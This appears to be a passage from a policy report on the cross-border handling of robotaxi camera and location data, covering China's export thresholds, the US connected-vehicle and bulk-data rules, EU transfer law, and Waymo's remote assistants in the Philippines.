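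An operator that exports data must also keep all the network traffic from the export for a week, a sample of that traffic for at least a month, and logs of each transfer for at least three years. The stored traffic can contain the footage itself, so the operator must add that traffic to its list of copies to delete.

### Tesla in China

Tesla is one foreign company affected by these restrictions. In 2021 the Chinese military reportedly banned Teslas from some of its sites because of the cars' cameras. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. Later that year Tesla said it had opened a data centre in China to store data from cars sold there. It also used maps from the Chinese company Baidu.

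Local storage made it harder for Tesla to train its driving software. In January 2025 Musk told investors that China would not let the company send training video out of the country, and that the American government would not let it train the software in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet, which are a poor substitute because they lack the matching data from a Tesla's own cameras and controls. These accounts predate the 2026 guidelines, and Tesla's arrangements may have changed since.

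Footage from Tesla's whole fleet in China is still likely to count as important data under the new thresholds, even with every face blurred, because the limit is 100,000 vehicles and Tesla sells several hundred thousand cars a year there. A small robotaxi operator would stay below that limit but could still exceed the limit on hours of video.

### The American rule on connected vehicles

The United States has focused on who supplies the technology. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on vehicles linked to China or Russia. It did so because Chinese and Russian companies could be forced to hand over data or to open cars on American roads to remote access, according to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*. MeriTalk reported that the White House mentioned location data, audio and video when the rule came out.

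The rule bans automated driving software and software that connects a car to outside networks if the software has a sufficient link to either country. The software ban starts with cars of model year 2027. Software developed before 17 March 2026 is exempt if nobody substantially modifies it later, according to *Biden Administration Bans "Nearly All" Chinese Vehicles*, from the American manufacturers' association NAM. That exemption is why DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) treats 17 March as the date carmakers must start complying. A similar ban on connectivity hardware, such as modems, starts with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year.

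From model year 2027, manufacturers with close enough links to China or Russia also cannot sell new connected cars containing the covered technology in the United States, even if they build them there. BIS can authorise exceptions, so a particular fleet may have an authorisation. The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which leaves out heavy driverless trucks, for which the department planned a separate rule.

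The connected vehicle rule does not regulate how long an operator keeps footage, where it is stored or who may watch it. An American robotaxi with no Chinese parts could send all its video to Beijing without breaking this particular rule. The hardware ban also does not cover cameras and lidar in themselves, although they produce the most revealing data.

A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, covers part of that gap. It bars or restricts deals that give China, Russia and four other countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. For precise location, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 devices, and a robotaxi company has far more riders than that. Even a single location record from a listed government site can count. The rule covers selling data, employing staff and hiring contractors, though the government permits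 some of these deals if security measures are in place. Ordinary street video does not clearly fall within the rule's categories.

### Transfers from Europe to the United States

Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that Waymo would soon start mapping streets and testing in Germany with specialist drivers. Waymo's cameras will therefore film pedestrians there before the company carries any paying passengers.

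Waymo says it may store and process Europeans' data in the United States. Its American and German companies are joint controllers for much of this work, and people can ask for the main points of the agreement between them. Waymo relies on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework to make the transfers lawful, since joint control alone does not. Under the framework, American companies certify that they follow a set of privacy principles. The European Commission decided in 2023 that data sent to certified companies are adequately protected. The Federal Trade Commission can act against Waymo if it breaks the principles, and Europeans can take some unresolved complaints to binding arbitration. A British extension covers transfers from the UK.

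For contractors in countries without such a decision, Waymo uses standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission that require the recipient to protect the data. These terms cannot stop the recipient's government from demanding the data, so the company sending the data must also assess that country's law.

The EU's Court of Justice could strike down the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, as it did two earlier frameworks in 2015 and 2020. It ruled against those largely because of American surveillance, and it allowed no grace period the second time. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to the present framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe. He appealed, and operators should check the outcome.

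If the framework fell, Waymo would probably turn to standard clauses for its own transfers too. The present clauses may not fit, because the Commission wrote them for recipients that the GDPR does not already cover, and the GDPR probably covers Waymo's American company directly. The Commission has planned another set for such cases. Encryption would protect footage that Waymo only stored in America, but engineers have to decrypt footage to work on it. The EDPB has said it knows of no technical measure that protects decrypted data where local law gives the authorities excessive access.

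An operator can prepare for a halt in data transfers by keeping European footage in Europe and having engineers there review it. It would then send abroad only the blurred clips needed for a specific fault. If transfers had to stop, the company would lose access to a few clips but could keep the service running.

### Chinese robotaxis in Europe

Europe has no ban equivalent to the American rule. Baidu and other Chinese developers have announced robotaxi services or trials in several European countries, some with Uber or Lyft. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and member states, and its wording may have changed since then.

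Privacy law already limits how companies can send fleet data across borders. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to Europeans' data and the company had not shown that the data were protected there to European standards. TikTok appealed. A Chinese robotaxi company that stored its video in Frankfurt but let engineers in Beijing watch it would face the same objection. However, privacy law does not cover a road map that contains no personal data, even if the map has military uses.

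Talks between the EU and China have so far dealt only with non-personal data. According to Geopolitechs, their most concrete result is an agreement to set up a working group on vehicle data. Chinese battery makers complain that the GDPR may count performance data linked to a vehicle's identification number as personal, which makes the data harder to send to research centres in China.

### Remote assistants in the Philippines

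In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Waymo's letter to Senator Markey later that month said that about half of the assistants on duty at any time were in two cities there. They work for contractors under Waymo's supervision. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

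Of seven companies, only Waymo had remote assistants abroad, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. His office objects that foreign laws may apply to overseas centres and that distance delays the video. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas staff and 150 for those in America. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds. Waymo's assistants only advise the car, which can reject their advice, so the delay matters less than it would if they were steering.

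Markey's office also cites a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. The case shows that cars can follow bad advice, but it is weak evidence against overseas staff because the office does not establish where the assistant worked.

The privacy risk depends on what the assistants can see and keep. Waymo limits each assistant's tools and bans personal devices from the operations floor. These measures make it harder for staff to leak video, but a government can still issue an order to the contractor. An operator can reduce that risk by streaming live video without storing it abroad, and by having the car blur number plates and distant faces before sending it. The operator could also route questions about passengers to domestic staff, so that cabin video never leaves the country.

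Waymo defends the overseas centres partly by saying that other centres can take over if one fails. It already has two American centres more than 1,000 miles apart, so the need for backup is a better reason to have several centres than to have them abroad.

Waymo plans to use both local and international remote assistants as it expands. If staff in the Philippines helped a car in Munich, showing them the street would count as a transfer of personal data under European law. The European Commission has made no adequacy decision for the Philippines, so Waymo would need standard contractual clauses with its contractor and an assessment of Philippine law.

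An earlier version of California's SB 1246 would have required both remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The enacted law requires only remote drivers to be in the country, according to CalMatters. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, so its Philippine centres can probably stay open. Tesla's assistants can drive a car at up to 10 mph, but they all work in Texas and California. Markey has planned a federal bill that would set standards for where assistants may work.

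### What localisation costs

The security case for localisation (keeping data inside a country) is strongest for information that a foreign state could not easily collect itself, such as the live positions of a whole fleet, repeated footage of a military gate, and remote commands, which a hostile state could use to stop thousands of cars at once. By contrast, an operator could send abroad a ten-second clip of a cyclist on an ordinary street, with the location removed, at little risk to national security.

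Localisation also fails to stop many leaks. The keys exposed in the Cariad case would have worked from any country, wherever the servers were. Keeping data in a country also makes it easier for that country's government to demand them, which may worry some passengers more than a foreign intelligence service does.

The main drawback of banning data exports is that engineers cannot pool rare events. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would meet it about every two days. If the company splits the fleet equally among three countries that forbid exports, each country's team would see a case about every six days and have to find the fault by itself. The company would also have to pay for three data centres and three groups of engineers, which a large operator can afford more easily than a new one.

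China's 2,000-hour limit on footage also covers labelled scenes, simulations and some algorithm data made from it, which restricts operators that want to share software lessons instead. Huld, in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, expects the procedures to be costly, especially for companies with several subsidiaries. China's industry ministry says it wants to make exports easier, according to China Electronics News (2026). Definite thresholds help companies plan. Bork, in *China Provides Clarity on Data Export*, says the rules are clearer but warns that they create new bureaucracy and ways to put pressure on companies.

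The rules give some support to the charge of protectionism. Under one Chinese test, certain technical data, such as design documents and source code, count as important if exporting them could affect the industry's competitiveness. That protects Chinese companies from rivals, whether or not the data would help a spy. The American rule excludes Chinese carmakers even if they build cars in America and store all their data there, which also shields American carmakers from competition. The security argument for this rule is stronger than it would be for a storage rule, however, because a company that writes a car's software updates can later change what data the car sends.

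The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* calls the earlier Californian bill's demand for a California driving licence "arbitrary". The criticism is fair on privacy grounds, since a driving licence doesn't stop anyone from copying video. A location rule at least determines which government can give orders to the assistant's employer.

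An operator's own rules can be narrower than a general ban on exports. For each country, the rules should list where each kind of data is stored, which staff and contractors abroad can open it, and which governments can give those people orders. Footage recorded near listed sensitive sites and live fleet positions would stay in the country by default. Other clips could leave once they are blurred and approved for a stated purpose, with a deletion date that also applies to the copy abroad.
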